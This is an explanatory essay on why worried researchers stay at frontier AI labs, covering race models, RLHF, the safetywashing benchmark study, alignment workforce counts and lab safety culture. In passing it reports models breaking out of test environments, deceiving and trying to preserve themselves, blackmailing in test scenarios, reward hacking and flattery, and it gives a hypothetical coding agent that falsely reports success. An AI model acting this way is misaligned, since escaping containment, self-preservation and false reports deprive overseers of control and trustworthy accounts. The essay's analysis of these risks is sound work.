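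Hubinger wrote that Anthropic was trying its best, but that it did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one. He worries mainly about future systems, as he had explained in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*.

Coxon and Hubinger agreed about the danger, but Coxon made models more capable, while Hubinger tries to make them safe. Some reasons for staying fit Hubinger's job much better. The fullest public explanations for staying come from people at Anthropic who work on safety, so they are weak evidence about why a typical pretraining engineer stays.

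### A less careful rival would take the lead

Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, replied to Coxon that AI developers continue despite the risk because they have commercial incentives and because they believe they are racing developers who would abuse the technology or build it less safely.

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and joined Anthropic in 2025, explained the second reason to the podcast host Rob Wiblin that July. He would like the world to develop AI much more slowly. But he expects that if Anthropic dropped out, its competitors would think "Now we have a better chance of winning" and find it easier to hire people who want to work at the frontier.

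Many people see the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would prefer that all held back, but each gains by going ahead. Karnofsky accepts that racing would be wrong in that situation, much as littering is, but he doesn't think the labs are in it. He thinks too many developers don't want to slow down, some because they don't believe in the risks and others perhaps because they don't care about them.

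That description is less convincing than it was in 2025. Izaguirre reports that days after Coxon resigned, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk all said that AI development needed to slow down. Such statements are easy to make, and a coordinated slowdown faces several obstacles. But if these companies would slow down together, their situation is much closer to a prisoner's dilemma, and racing becomes harder to defend by Karnofsky's own standard. Coxon told Axios that "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China sometimes helped to justify pushing ahead.

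Invented numbers make the argument easier to test. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20% without a careful lab. A careful lab would have a one in three chance of leading when dangerous systems arrive, and the risk would halve if it led. With the lab, the total risk is (2/3 × 20%) + (1/3 × 10%), or 16.7%, so the lab has made the world safer.

Now suppose that adding one more strong competitor also speeds up the race and leaves everyone less time for safety. The risk rises to 25% if another lab leads and 12.5% if the careful lab does. The overall risk is then 20.8%, slightly higher than if the careful lab had never existed.

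A careful lab might also reduce risk without being in the lead. Karnofsky hopes that Anthropic can develop safety measures that are easy enough for competitors to adopt. If adopting them cut the risk under other labs by a tenth, from 25% to 22.5%, the total risk would fall to 19.2%.

| Illustrative case | Risk if another lab leads | Risk if the careful lab leads | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| No careful lab | 20% | – | 20% |
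| Careful lab, no effect on the race | 20% | 10% | 16.7% |
| Careful lab speeds up the race | 25% | 12.5% | 20.8% |
| It speeds up the race, and others copy its safety measures | 22.5% | 12.5% | 19.2% |

Without copying, the total risk is *b*(1 − *pr*), where *b* is the risk if another lab leads, *p* is the careful lab's chance of leading, and *r* is the share of the risk that its leadership removes. With the numbers above, the lab does more good than harm as long as its presence raises *b* from 20% to no more than 24%. If its leadership removed only a quarter of the risk, the limit would be 21.8%, so fairly small errors in these estimates can reverse the conclusion.

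The chance of leading is probably the easiest of these quantities to estimate, using each lab's computing power and its record of building the most capable model. Outsiders could estimate how much safer one lab is than another by running the same tests on both labs' models and procedures. The Associated Press' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models, like OpenAI's, broke out of their test environments in summer 2026. This is evidence against a very large difference in safety between the two labs, but it is weak evidence of how either would handle superintelligence.

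The effect on the race is hardest to estimate because it depends on what competitors would otherwise have done. Internal records could show whether a rival's launch had led a lab to shorten its safety testing. Seeing how other labs respond when one pauses alone would also help. The pauses after the break-outs are a poor test of this because OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some evaluations at about the same time.

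### The race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how competition might affect safety. In it, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and *μ*, and each team chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score wins, then succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

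Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. A team doesn't mind who succeeds if *e* is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own, and all *n* teams choose the same safety level *s*. Each then wins with probability 1/*n*. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of a rival is worth *se* to the team, so its expected gain is *εse*/*μ*. But lower safety also makes the wins it would have had anyway more dangerous, for an expected loss of *ε*/*n*. The gain equals the loss at *s* = *μ*/(*en*), where no team has a reason to change its safety level. If that formula gives more than 1, the teams settle at total safety.

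If *μ* and *e* are both 1, the chance of disaster is 50% with two teams, 67% with three and 80% with five. With two teams, halving the enmity reduces the chance of disaster to zero. Extra competitors usually make the race more dangerous, but they can make it safer when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than skimping on safety.

Knowing more about the teams' capabilities can increase the danger. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and a *μ* of 2, the formulas give a risk of zero when neither team knows any capabilities, 33% when each knows only its own, and 42% when each knows both. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to compensate with fewer precautions. When all capabilities are public, the leading team can take only as many precautions as its lead allows, so a close race is the most dangerous.

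Enmity corresponds to part of what Marks described, the fear that a rival would abuse a system that worked. That fear gives teams a reason to stay in the race, but in the model it also makes every team take more risks. If Coxon is right that lab staff sometimes exaggerate how bad a rival's victory would be, their fear may be adding to the danger.

Armstrong and colleagues assume that all the teams have the same attitudes, so their model can't show whether a careful lab should exist. It also leaves out the competitors Karnofsky describes, who don't believe in the danger. If those competitors would never take precautions, another company couldn't make them less careful, though it could still make them hurry. The model fits best when every company in the race fears disaster, as their leaders now say they do.

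### Safety research needs frontier models

Nolan reports that two days before Coxon resigned, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that making future AI safe would require more powerful AI. But Pachocki also called the race towards self-improving models risky, and favoured both voluntary slowing and binding rules on all companies.

Marks explains how stronger AI is supposed to help with alignment. Researchers can nudge current models towards better behaviour but cannot reliably align them. "Insofar as there is a plan", he writes, it is to make AIs good enough at alignment training to align their successors better than people can align AIs now. The plan could fail if one generation has a hidden fault, because it may then do the alignment work badly and people may be unable to tell.

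Paul Christiano thinks no single current approach has a better than even chance of keeping superintelligence under control, according to *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026). He too describes the hope that AI systems will find the solution while they are rapidly improving themselves.

Some safety problems appear only in capable models. Coxon told Axios that models' ability to recognise when they are being tested is now "just a daily fact" of working with them. Researchers could not have studied that behaviour properly in a model too weak to detect a test. Karnofsky adds that a company at the frontier can collect evidence about what advanced AI can do and try out policies that regulators might later require.

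But a researcher who needs today's strongest model does not necessarily need a stronger one. A lab could stop there and spend years studying the models it has. To justify building a stronger model, its staff must also believe that a rival would build one anyway, or that only a stronger model could do the research.

The argument therefore explains Hubinger's job much better than Coxon's former one. Pretraining researchers supply the models that alignment researchers study, but each improvement they make also leaves less time to study one model before the next arrives.

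### Insiders can influence decisions

Hubinger, who posts on the forum LessWrong as evhub, wrote there that a core responsibility of Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team is to identify where the company might be making a safety mistake. He also asked outsiders for suggestions, but said he had already heard the suggestion to shut the company down.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith joined Anthropic in November 2025 to help design Claude's character. Critics had argued that people who want to restrain AI development should work outside AI companies, which have strong incentives to resist restraint. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith answers that a lab can set a good example in testing for danger, share credible evidence of it, and support regulation, all of which could help restrain AI development beyond the lab itself.

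Christiano sits on OpenAI's board and its safety committee, which gives him more formal power than most insiders. He thinks there is a one in three chance that the current trajectory will lead within a year to superintelligence able to overthrow the government. He wants labs to pause algorithmic progress until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. OpenAI's response will be a fair test of what a worried insider can achieve.

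Alex Turner, who puts the chance of an AI takeover at about one in three, tried and failed to influence Google while he was a researcher at Google DeepMind. Stan reports that Turner tried to stop Google's deal with the Pentagon by sending Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, 25 pages of contract terms and oversight measures. By Turner's account, Google signed the deal while senior policy staff were still reviewing these proposals. Turner has since left.

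One failure does not show that insiders are powerless. The public is more likely to hear about failures than successes, because people describe failures when they resign, while an insider who talks a manager out of a dangerous experiment rarely makes the news. For the same reason, outsiders cannot easily check an insider's claim to have influence. Employees can at least ask themselves which decisions would have gone differently without them.

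Carlsmith set some of his limits before he started at Anthropic. The company must approve what he publishes about his work there, but he may write freely about other subjects if he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. If he finds that he can't write as much or as openly as he wants, he will treat that as a strong reason to leave. Setting a condition in advance makes it harder to get used to a series of small compromises.

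### The benefits may outweigh the risk

Karnofsky suspects that some people in the industry would accept a 10% chance of destroying the world alongside a 10% chance of building the most successful business ever. Worried lab researchers seldom give this as their own reason for staying, and Karnofsky stresses that he is not one of the people he describes. He thinks humanity is taking far more risk than it should, but gives roughly even odds that things go well even if it remains reckless.

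Izaguirre reports that OpenAI's representative at the New York hearing, Morgan Dwyer, rejected this kind of trade-off. Asked to quantify the worst-case risk, Dwyer said it did not matter whether the chance of catastrophe was 1%, 10% or 20%, because none of these levels was "remotely acceptable".

Large benefits are a reason to build advanced AI at some point, but not necessarily soon. About 0.75% of the world's population dies each year. Even if advanced AI would end all deaths at once, a one-year delay would lead to the deaths of about that share of people now alive. For those people alone, the delay would be worth it if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points, for example from 10% to 9%. The case for waiting is stronger if future generations count too.

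Someone who accepts this arithmetic could still oppose a delay if they thought the extra year would achieve nothing, perhaps because only their own lab would wait. In that case, the disagreement would again be about what rivals would do, and the size of the benefits would hardly matter.

### One person's exit changes little

Karnofsky thinks that if everyone who shares his worries stayed away from AI companies, there would be "a slight slowing down, but not a large slowing down", because others would take the investment and much of the talent. He would welcome the slowdown but thinks the overall result would be bad. A single resignation should matter far less, especially if the lab can hire someone almost as good.

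Coxon anticipated this reply. He asked lab researchers whether they should quietly keep working because "it's happening anyway" or use the moment to call for different conditions.

One researcher's small effect on extinction risk can still matter because so many lives are at stake. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 5,000 capabilities researchers together raise the chance of human extinction by five percentage points. Each researcher's average share is 0.001 percentage points, or 80,000 expected deaths in a population of 8 billion. If replacements would do 99% of the same work, each researcher still accounts for 800 expected deaths. Some people reject this way of reasoning about tiny probabilities, but anyone who uses it to justify a small contribution to alignment has to apply it to a small contribution to the danger too.

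A public resignation can also have effects that remain after the researcher is replaced. Coxon's post had more than 115 million views within about a day, and the industry leaders' calls for a slowdown came within days. He may not have caused them, since Pachocki had favoured slowing before the resignation. The next person to resign should not expect the same audience either. According to Axios, the warning became far more explosive when Hubinger backed it, so the effect of Coxon's resignation depended partly on someone who had stayed.

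### Every lab can use the same reasoning

Coxon described a belief among Anthropic's staff that no rival would act as responsibly as they would. Employees of any lab can believe this about their own lab, but at most one lab's employees can be right. Suppose three equally careful labs each think the risk is 10% if they lead and 20% if another lab does. All three conclude that they should stay in the race. But because they are equally careful, the risk is the same whoever leads, and each extra competitor only adds pressure to hurry.

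This does not prove that every lab is wrong, because one may really be more careful than the rest. Carlsmith feels worse about a world without Anthropic than about the present one. He thinks the company is a net benefit to the world in expectation, though he is less sure than he would like to be.

He also thinks he could be right to work there even if the company did more harm than good, provided his own work helped. He knows safety-focused people at institutions he considers much more likely to be harmful, and thinks they are right to be there. This argument is plausible for someone whose work is mostly protective, but it is much harder to apply to someone whose job is to make the next model stronger, since that work is a large part of the harm.

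Carlsmith accepts that the concentration of safety talent at Anthropic could encourage group-think and make people less willing to criticise the company. He joined anyway, partly because he thought the job there suited him better than a similar one elsewhere.

### Pay, equity and status

Coxon left Anthropic two months before his shares would have vested, which Fortune (2026) took as a sign that he meant what he said. He still has a financial interest in the industry through his shares in OpenAI. Most of his former colleagues had more to lose by leaving, as Anthropic was preparing to go public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion.

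Karnofsky's stake is unusually large because his wife co-founded Anthropic and is its president. Wiblin acknowledges in his introduction to the interview that nobody could see Karnofsky as independent, wherever he worked. Alignment staff are highly paid too, so money gives people a reason to stay at a lab, but not necessarily to prefer capabilities research.

Marks reports that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Senior staff probably own the most shares, so they should be the least worried if money simply blinded people to the danger. Money may affect what people do about the danger more than whether they see it. Someone can sincerely believe there is a 10% chance of extinction and still find the arguments for staying more persuasive because leaving would be expensive.

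Status and colleagues can have the same effect. A researcher at a leading lab works on famous systems with people they admire, most of whom have also decided to stay. Carlsmith worries that an AI company may be an echo chamber and that people easily absorb the views around them. He plans to keep talking to people who disagree, and to arrange his finances so that he can comfortably leave or see his shares lose value.

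Experiments outside AI support the worry. In the 1990s the economist Linda Babcock and colleagues gave pairs of people the same evidence from a lawsuit and asked them to predict the judge's award. Those playing the plaintiff predicted larger awards than those playing the defendant, even though accurate predictions earned them money. The gap was much smaller when people learned their role only after reading the evidence. No similar study of frontier lab staff appears to exist.

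Carlsmith published his main views on AI risk before he joined Anthropic, so his job there is less likely to have biased them. His favourable judgement of the company is more likely to be biased, because he published it when he was about to join.

An argument can be sound even if the person making it profits from the conclusion. Incentives are a poor guide to who is right, because almost any statement could benefit the speaker in some way. Some people dismissed Hubinger's warning as fear marketing before the share sale, but a reassuring statement would have looked just as convenient. A commenter on *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* suggested that a call to prioritise safety may be more credible from someone whose shares could lose value as a result.

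Anyone can check the arithmetic in the careful lab argument, but outsiders often cannot check the estimates that go into it, so a financial interest distorts the estimates more. Suppose the lab speeds up the race as in the example, and its real chance of leading is one in three. An employee who optimistically puts that chance at one in two would calculate a total risk of 18.8%, below the 20% without the lab, and would stay. The true risk would be 20.8%, which is higher than without the lab.

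## Capabilities researchers who take up alignment, and where the two kinds of work overlap

Some capabilities researchers respond to existential risk by moving to alignment work. They may do so because they now expect advanced AI sooner, because an AI model has visibly failed, or because an alignment problem suits their existing skills. Most who have publicly explained such a move are famous, so their accounts are a poor guide to how often ordinary engineers change fields, or why.

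### Moves towards alignment

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and LeCun, turned to safety research largely because he came to expect human-level AI sooner. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, he recalls thinking that human-level AI was so far away that it would probably work quite differently from current methods, which made it hard to design safety mechanisms. He was glad that other people studied safety, and kept trying to give neural networks deliberate reasoning.

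After ChatGPT came out, Bengio told the US Senate in July 2023 that he and many other AI researchers had once thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, but now believed it could come within a few years or decades. AI that arrives that soon is more likely to resemble existing systems, so he had less reason for his earlier doubt about designing safety mechanisms for it.

Failures in existing models mattered more to Bengio's next step, founding the non-profit LawZero in June 2025. His *Introducing LawZero* cited evidence that frontier models deceive, cheat, hack and try to preserve themselves. LawZero is designing an AI to make honest predictions, and Bengio now thinks this AI could become a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees. In January 2026 he told Fortune (2026) that his optimism had risen "by a big margin" over the past year. Critics doubt that the design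 would be so reliable in practice and think the frontier labs may move too fast for it to matter.

Bengio cited failures in other people's models, but Dario Amodei saw one at his own lab and co-wrote OpenAI's 2016 report on the boat-racing program that circled in a lagoon. The boat illustrated a worry he already had, as he had co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* earlier that year. He later said that the OpenAI staff who founded Anthropic believed that models would keep improving with more computing power, but that scale alone would not give them good values. They started the company to work on both scaling and values, so they did not leave capabilities research when they founded it.

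Ilya Sutskever has also worked on both capabilities and alignment. In July 2023, while he was OpenAI's chief scientist, he began co-leading a team to align superintelligence, which OpenAI said could arrive within the decade. He left OpenAI in May 2024 and later founded Safe Superintelligence, according to Fortune (2024). He said little publicly about why he left. His new company promised to advance capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead.

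John Schulman's skills suited alignment unusually well because he had led the development of the reinforcement learning algorithm that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT. He moved from OpenAI to Anthropic in August 2024 to deepen his "focus on AI alignment" and return to hands-on technical work, as Goldman (2025) reports in *OpenAI cofounder John Schulman is joining Mira Murati’s startup*. He said OpenAI's leaders had been very committed to alignment research, so he was not leaving in protest.

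Jacob Hilton, a colleague, also studied reinforcement learning at OpenAI, from 2018 to 2023. He now runs the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*. Both men could use what they already knew, as some of the researchers who told Gates they were interested in alignment had also wanted to do.

### Moves towards capabilities

Schulman stayed at Anthropic for five months before joining Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up founded by Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer. Anthropic said he wanted to "pursue new opportunities", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder John Schulman's brief stint at Anthropic comes to an end*. Thinking Machines Lab later began selling a service for adapting models to particular uses, which can serve either capabilities or alignment research.

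In April 2025, Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett left the research group Epoch AI to found Mechanize. The company builds simulated workplaces where AI agents can practise, and its stated aim is to automate the whole economy. The founders argued that this would bring enormous growth and much higher living standards.

Some people in AI safety felt betrayed. On a forum for effective altruists, the user casebash complained about an unnamed new company founded by three people from the same forecasting or evaluation organisation. Casebash argued that such organisations benefit from hiring people who disagree about the risks, but that others will share information with them only if the less worried staff do not use it to "cash in on the AI boom".

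The concern about trust is reasonable, but Epoch AI measures AI progress and does not mainly do alignment research, so its staff never all shared one view of the danger. An organisation that refused to hire anyone who might later join a capabilities company would also lose the variety of opinion that casebash values.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

In 2017, OpenAI and DeepMind published a method in which people compare pairs of video clips. It became known as reinforcement learning from human feedback, and OpenAI later used it to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Before applying the method, developers usually train the model to imitate good answers written by people.

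1. **Collect comparisons.** The model writes several answers to the same request, and a person ranks them. About 40 contractors did this for InstructGPT. A ranking of four answers yields six pairs, each with a winner and a loser.

2. **Train a reward model.** A second network gives every answer a score, *r*. If answers A and B have scores *r*(A) and *r*(B), the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 1 ÷ (1 + e^(*r*(B) − *r*(A))). Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions match the human choices as closely as possible. The reward model can then score answers that no person has read.

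3. **Optimise the language model.** The language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers subtract a penalty, *β* × ln(*p*/*p*₀), where *p* is the probability that the model now gives an answer, *p*₀ is the probability it gave that answer before this step, and *β* sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty discourages the model from drifting into strange answers that the reward model happens to overrate.

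OpenAI's contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The extra training for the largest InstructGPT model took less than 2% of the computing power used to pretrain GPT-3.

The gain took so little extra training because GPT-3 already had much of the necessary knowledge. Pretraining had taught it to continue text, so it might follow a question with more questions, and the comparisons taught it to answer instead. Alignment researchers see this as progress in making a system do what its user intends, which also makes it a better product from a product manager's point of view.

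But the method rewards answers that people approve of, which are not always correct or honest. In one of the 2017 experiments, a simulated robot hand learned to hover between the camera and a ball so that it only appeared to grasp the ball. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had become too flattering. The company had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward.

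Schulman and Hilton studied this weakness with their colleague Leo Gao in 2022. They used a large reward model as a stand-in for human judgement, trained smaller reward models to copy it, and optimised language models to score well on the copies. The scores from the copies kept rising, but the score from the stand-in rose at first and then fell, roughly following *d*(*a* − *b* ln *d*), where *d* measures how far the language model has moved from its starting point, and *a* and *b* depend on the reward model. If *a* is 1 and *b* is 0.5, the stand-in's score peaks when *d* is about 2.7, and the whole gain is gone when *d* reaches about 7.4.

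Alignment researchers disagree about whether the commercial success of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) was good for safety. Critics argue that RLHF helped make ChatGPT possible, which drew in investment and left less time for harder alignment problems. Paul Christiano, who led the early work at OpenAI, replied in 2023 that developers would soon have made models useful some other way, and that researchers had to try the simplest approach before they could improve on it. The InstructGPT results partly support his first point, because contractors preferred even models trained only to imitate good answers over the original GPT-3. The results don't show how much the further improvement from RLHF affected competition between AI developers.

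### The safetywashing study

If better products and better alignment can come from the same work, a company can present one as the other. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested how easily this could happen with the benchmarks researchers used to measure safety.

They collected the scores of 26 chat models on a dozen ordinary benchmarks in subjects such as mathematics and general knowledge. Using a statistical technique called principal component analysis, they reduced these to one capabilities score per model, which captured about 71% of the variation. They then compared the models' capability ranking with their ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100% means that the two rankings are identical, and a negative figure means that more capable models tended to score as less safe. For comparison, ordinary capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5%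 on average.

| Safety benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answers questions about long texts correctly | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives good answers in conversation | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats demographic groups alike | 33.2% |
| Human jailbreaks | Resists prompts written to defeat its safeguards | −31.4% |
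| Sycophancy | Does not just repeat the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Ren and colleagues concluded that scores on around half of the safety benchmarks they studied largely tracked general capability. A lab could raise its scores on those benchmarks by training a bigger model, without doing any safety research.

Small choices in how a model's confidence is scored can determine how closely the score tracks accuracy. If one model assigns 95% confidence to each answer and is right 95% of the time, and another assigns 60% and is right 60% of the time, both are perfectly calibrated, meaning their confidence matches their accuracy. The Brier score, a common measure of forecasting error, is 0.0475 for the first and 0.24 for the second because it also penalises wrong answers. Among the chat models, Brier scores correlated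 with accuracy at 95.5%, compared with 20.1% for a measure that isolates calibration.

The study is stronger as a criticism of benchmarks than as a criticism of alignment research. Its two alignment benchmarks, MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, measure which answers people like and do little to identify systems that behave well only when watched. Ren and colleagues also called alignment theory a counterproductive guide to safety research, but that does not follow from the correlations they found. A method could also make a model safer even if more capable models tend to score higher on the benchmark used to measure it. The team replied that researchers would need to hold the model constant to show this, and that norms like this tend to break down once a benchmark becomes popular.

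### Later measurements

The models in that study are now old, with Llama-3 70B among the strongest. Newer work supports the warning about benchmarks, but its findings are more varied.

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more strongly related to capability benchmarks than to others with the same label. For example, one question in BBQ, a popular bias test, says that Maria and John often go to the gym and asks who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might one that reasons badly. Accuracy on BBQ was more closely related to scores on reasoning benchmarks than to scores on other bias benchmarks. BBQ is often the only measure of bias that companies report when they release a model.

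Agents are harder to rank. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) studied up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025 and measured capability with tests of academic knowledge. More knowledgeable models completed more customer service tasks (a correlation of 0.60), but were more likely to blackmail people or leak information in fictional scenarios (knowledge had a correlation of −0.44 with avoiding this behavior). With 40 models, the second correlation shrank to −0.16, so the result may partly reflect which models the team happened to test.

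Wang and colleagues also found that labelling every record of an agent's behaviour "unsafe" would earn a headline score of 0.69 on one benchmark, higher than the scores of five of the 21 models that gave valid answers. Another benchmark counts a harmful task as safely handled if the agent attempts it and fails, so an incompetent model can look safe. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests whether models choose to use dangerous capabilities, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between general capability and safe behaviour.

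These results make it hard to argue that greater capability alone makes models safer. They don't form a trend, though, because the teams used different models and measured capability differently.

### Real contributions and relabelled product work

Because the two fields overlap, a researcher who trains reward models might make a model more honest without changing jobs. The overlap also makes it easy for companies to describe ordinary product work as safety work. Ren and colleagues add that people often treat a paper as safety research because a safety team wrote it, and that researchers may describe capabilities work as safety work to win grants.

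Suppose Amira gets her transfer to the alignment team, where she works on a coding agent that sometimes claims success when it has failed. Out of 100 tasks, the agent completes 60 and falsely reports success on half of the other 40, so it makes 20 false reports. Amira could train it to be a better programmer, so that it completes 80 tasks and still falsely reports success on half of its failures. Or she could train it to admit failure more often, so that it still completes 60 tasks but falsely reports success on only a quarter of its failures. Either way, false reports fall to 10.

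The difference appears when the tasks get harder. If the better programmer now completes 40 of 100 tasks, it makes 30 false reports. If the more honest agent completes only 20, it makes 20 false reports. Customers might prefer the better programmer, and Amira could truthfully say that her work had halved the number of false reports. But only the other project made the agent more honest, since the better programmer lies in half of its failures and the more honest agent lies in a quarter.

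This test is less useful when a method improves both honesty and skill, as human feedback sometimes does. Amira could then compare the method with other ways of gaining the same amount of skill. If it produces a more honest agent than the others do, it contributes to safety as well as making a better product.

### The community newcomers join

A capabilities researcher who moves to alignment also has to learn different standards of evidence. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) argues that mainstream AI researchers try to show what a system can do on average, while alignment researchers need evidence about what it won't do even in the worst case. A 99.9% success rate may be excellent for a product, but the remaining 0.1% matters more if it could include a catastrophe.

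Newcomers also enter a close social network. Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues at Princeton studied how it formed, and argue that overlapping groups interested in effective altruism, existential risk and longtermism (the view that protecting the far future is a moral priority) have merged into a single community with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. The study examined the community's online forums and career advice, forecasting, research, and prize competitions, according to a summary by Princeton CITP, the university's centre for technology policy. A student might therefore discover the alignment problem, choose a career and find a first research project without leaving the network.

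Ahmed has since become more openly critical. In UCLA DataX's *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed*, she objects that a niche set of ideas has captured policymakers' imaginations, and argues that experts on the social effects of AI deserve at least as much attention. "Niche" seems too strong, given how many researchers in the AI Impacts surveys took catastrophe seriously. But officials who listen mainly to leaders of safety organisations will hear more worried views than are typical of the field.

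People in the community are connected by funding and friendships. Transformer reports that Coefficient Giving, which it discloses is its main funder, has committed more than $205 million to work on advanced AI since January 2024. Many researchers in the San Francisco Bay Area have friends or partners at the labs whose models they assess. Critics say these ties encourage groupthink, and that newcomers to interpretability sometimes reinvent methods because they ignore mainstream language research. Naomi Saphra, who studies interpretability at Harvard, compared academics' old suspicion of alignment to how people feel about someone "trying to recruit you to their religion".

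Researchers inside the network mostly defend it for its speed. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that even a fast conference takes about three months to publish a paper, which is a very long time at the frontier. Alex Altair, an independent researcher, said that hiring someone he knows saves him from vetting a stranger. Another problem with conference review is that overworked reviewers increasingly hand the job to chatbots.

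Alignment papers need some outside checks, even when speed is a good reason to publish them before formal review. Navaie examined ten alignment papers and found that none cited an independent replication, audit or outside test of its main claim, though nine discussed their limitations seriously. The sample is small, so the true share of papers with independent checks could be as high as 28%. Capabilities researchers who join from outside could help check results, because they have the skills to repeat the experiments and fewer friendships in the field to protect.

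The network is also less separate from the rest of the field than some critics suggest. *A World in which AI Evaluates AI*, a sociological study of collaboration in AI safety, found that researchers with credentials in both worlds connect universities with companies.

### How many people work on alignment

By one estimate, the equivalent of about 600 full-time staff worked on technical AI safety in September 2025, twice as many as in 2022. Another 500 worked on policy, governance and advocacy. The technical figure covers alignment, interpretability, testing and security, so the number working on alignment alone is smaller.

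The estimate adds up staff at known safety organisations, which leaves out many academics and Chinese groups. It also relies on guesses about how many people work at each organisation. For example, it lists ten people at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, but a member of the centre counted about 18. If the technical workforce kept growing at its earlier rate of 21% a year, it would have reached about 750 by September 2026.

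No comparable count of capabilities researchers seems to exist, so any ratio between the two groups is partly a guess. Conference papers offer a rougher comparison. Using titles and abstracts, a language model classified by subject every paper accepted since 2019 at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the leading machine learning conferences. Safety papers rose from 0.3% of the total in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026, not counting that year's NeurIPS. The 2026 papers included 999 on safety, about one for every eleven on other subjects.

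That ratio is a poor measure of the balance inside frontier labs. Many of the other papers have nothing to do with making frontier models more capable, and the labs keep much of their capabilities research secret.

The overlap between the fields also makes safety papers harder to count. Training methods for alignment, the category closest to human feedback, account for 457 of the 2,328 safety papers since 2019, and it may not be clear from an abstract whether a method makes models safer or just more useful. Excluding the category would lower safety's share for the whole period from 4.2% to 3.4%. Only nine papers dealt with AI control, the study of how to use a model safely even if it is misaligned.

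Most of the recent growth in safety papers has come from outside the established safety network. Five of the nine safety papers in 2019 were linked to a known safety organisation or funder, compared with 150 of the 954 papers from 2026 whose full text was available. The list of organisations is incomplete, so the true number is probably higher. Even so, many researchers now seem to be taking up safety questions while staying in their current jobs.

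## How researchers' attitudes shape a lab's safety culture

A lab can employ many worried researchers and still take large risks, because its actions also depend on its safety culture, the shared habits and expectations that shape how it handles danger when safety conflicts with speed or cost. Researchers' attitudes can change that culture by affecting who gets computing power and staff, who can delay a training run or release, what leaders reward, and who joins or leaves. No published study appears to have followed this process inside a frontier lab. The evidence comes from theory developed in older industries, ratings of company documents, and a few episodes that became public.

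### Safety culture in other industries

After the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that catastrophic accidents are unavoidable in any sufficiently complex system. Partly in response, other researchers studied how the organisations running aircraft carriers, nuclear power plants and electricity grids managed to avoid such accidents, and called them high-reliability organisations. *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (Dietterich, 2018) describes the five attributes the researchers found in these organisations.

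Staff in such organisations study every known failure and near miss, and treat a long run without failures as a sign that they aren't looking hard enough. Managers hire people with varied expertise so that somebody will question the obvious explanation of a strange event. A small group watches constantly for behaviour that the system's known inputs don't explain. Teams practise improvising together. Staff of any rank can raise an alarm and halt operations.

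Frontier labs would find these habits hard to copy. A carrier's crew can rehearse the same operations for years, while a lab replaces its best model every few months and must run the new one to learn some of what it can do. Dietterich nevertheless concluded that only organisations that can maintain high reliability should deploy AI where errors could be catastrophic.

The sociologist Ron Westrum classified organisations by how they handle bad news. In a "pathological" organisation, managers punish whoever brings a warning, so people hide problems. In a "bureaucratic" one, a warning goes to the proper department and may get no further. In a "generative" one, managers look for warnings and act on them, whoever they come from. Later safety researchers replaced the middle category with three, making a five-step scale. Reactive organisations act after an accident, calculative ones rely on procedures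 and figures, and proactive ones look for trouble in advance. A company can be at different points on the scale for different problems. It might welcome reports of stolen passwords but ignore reports of strange model behaviour.

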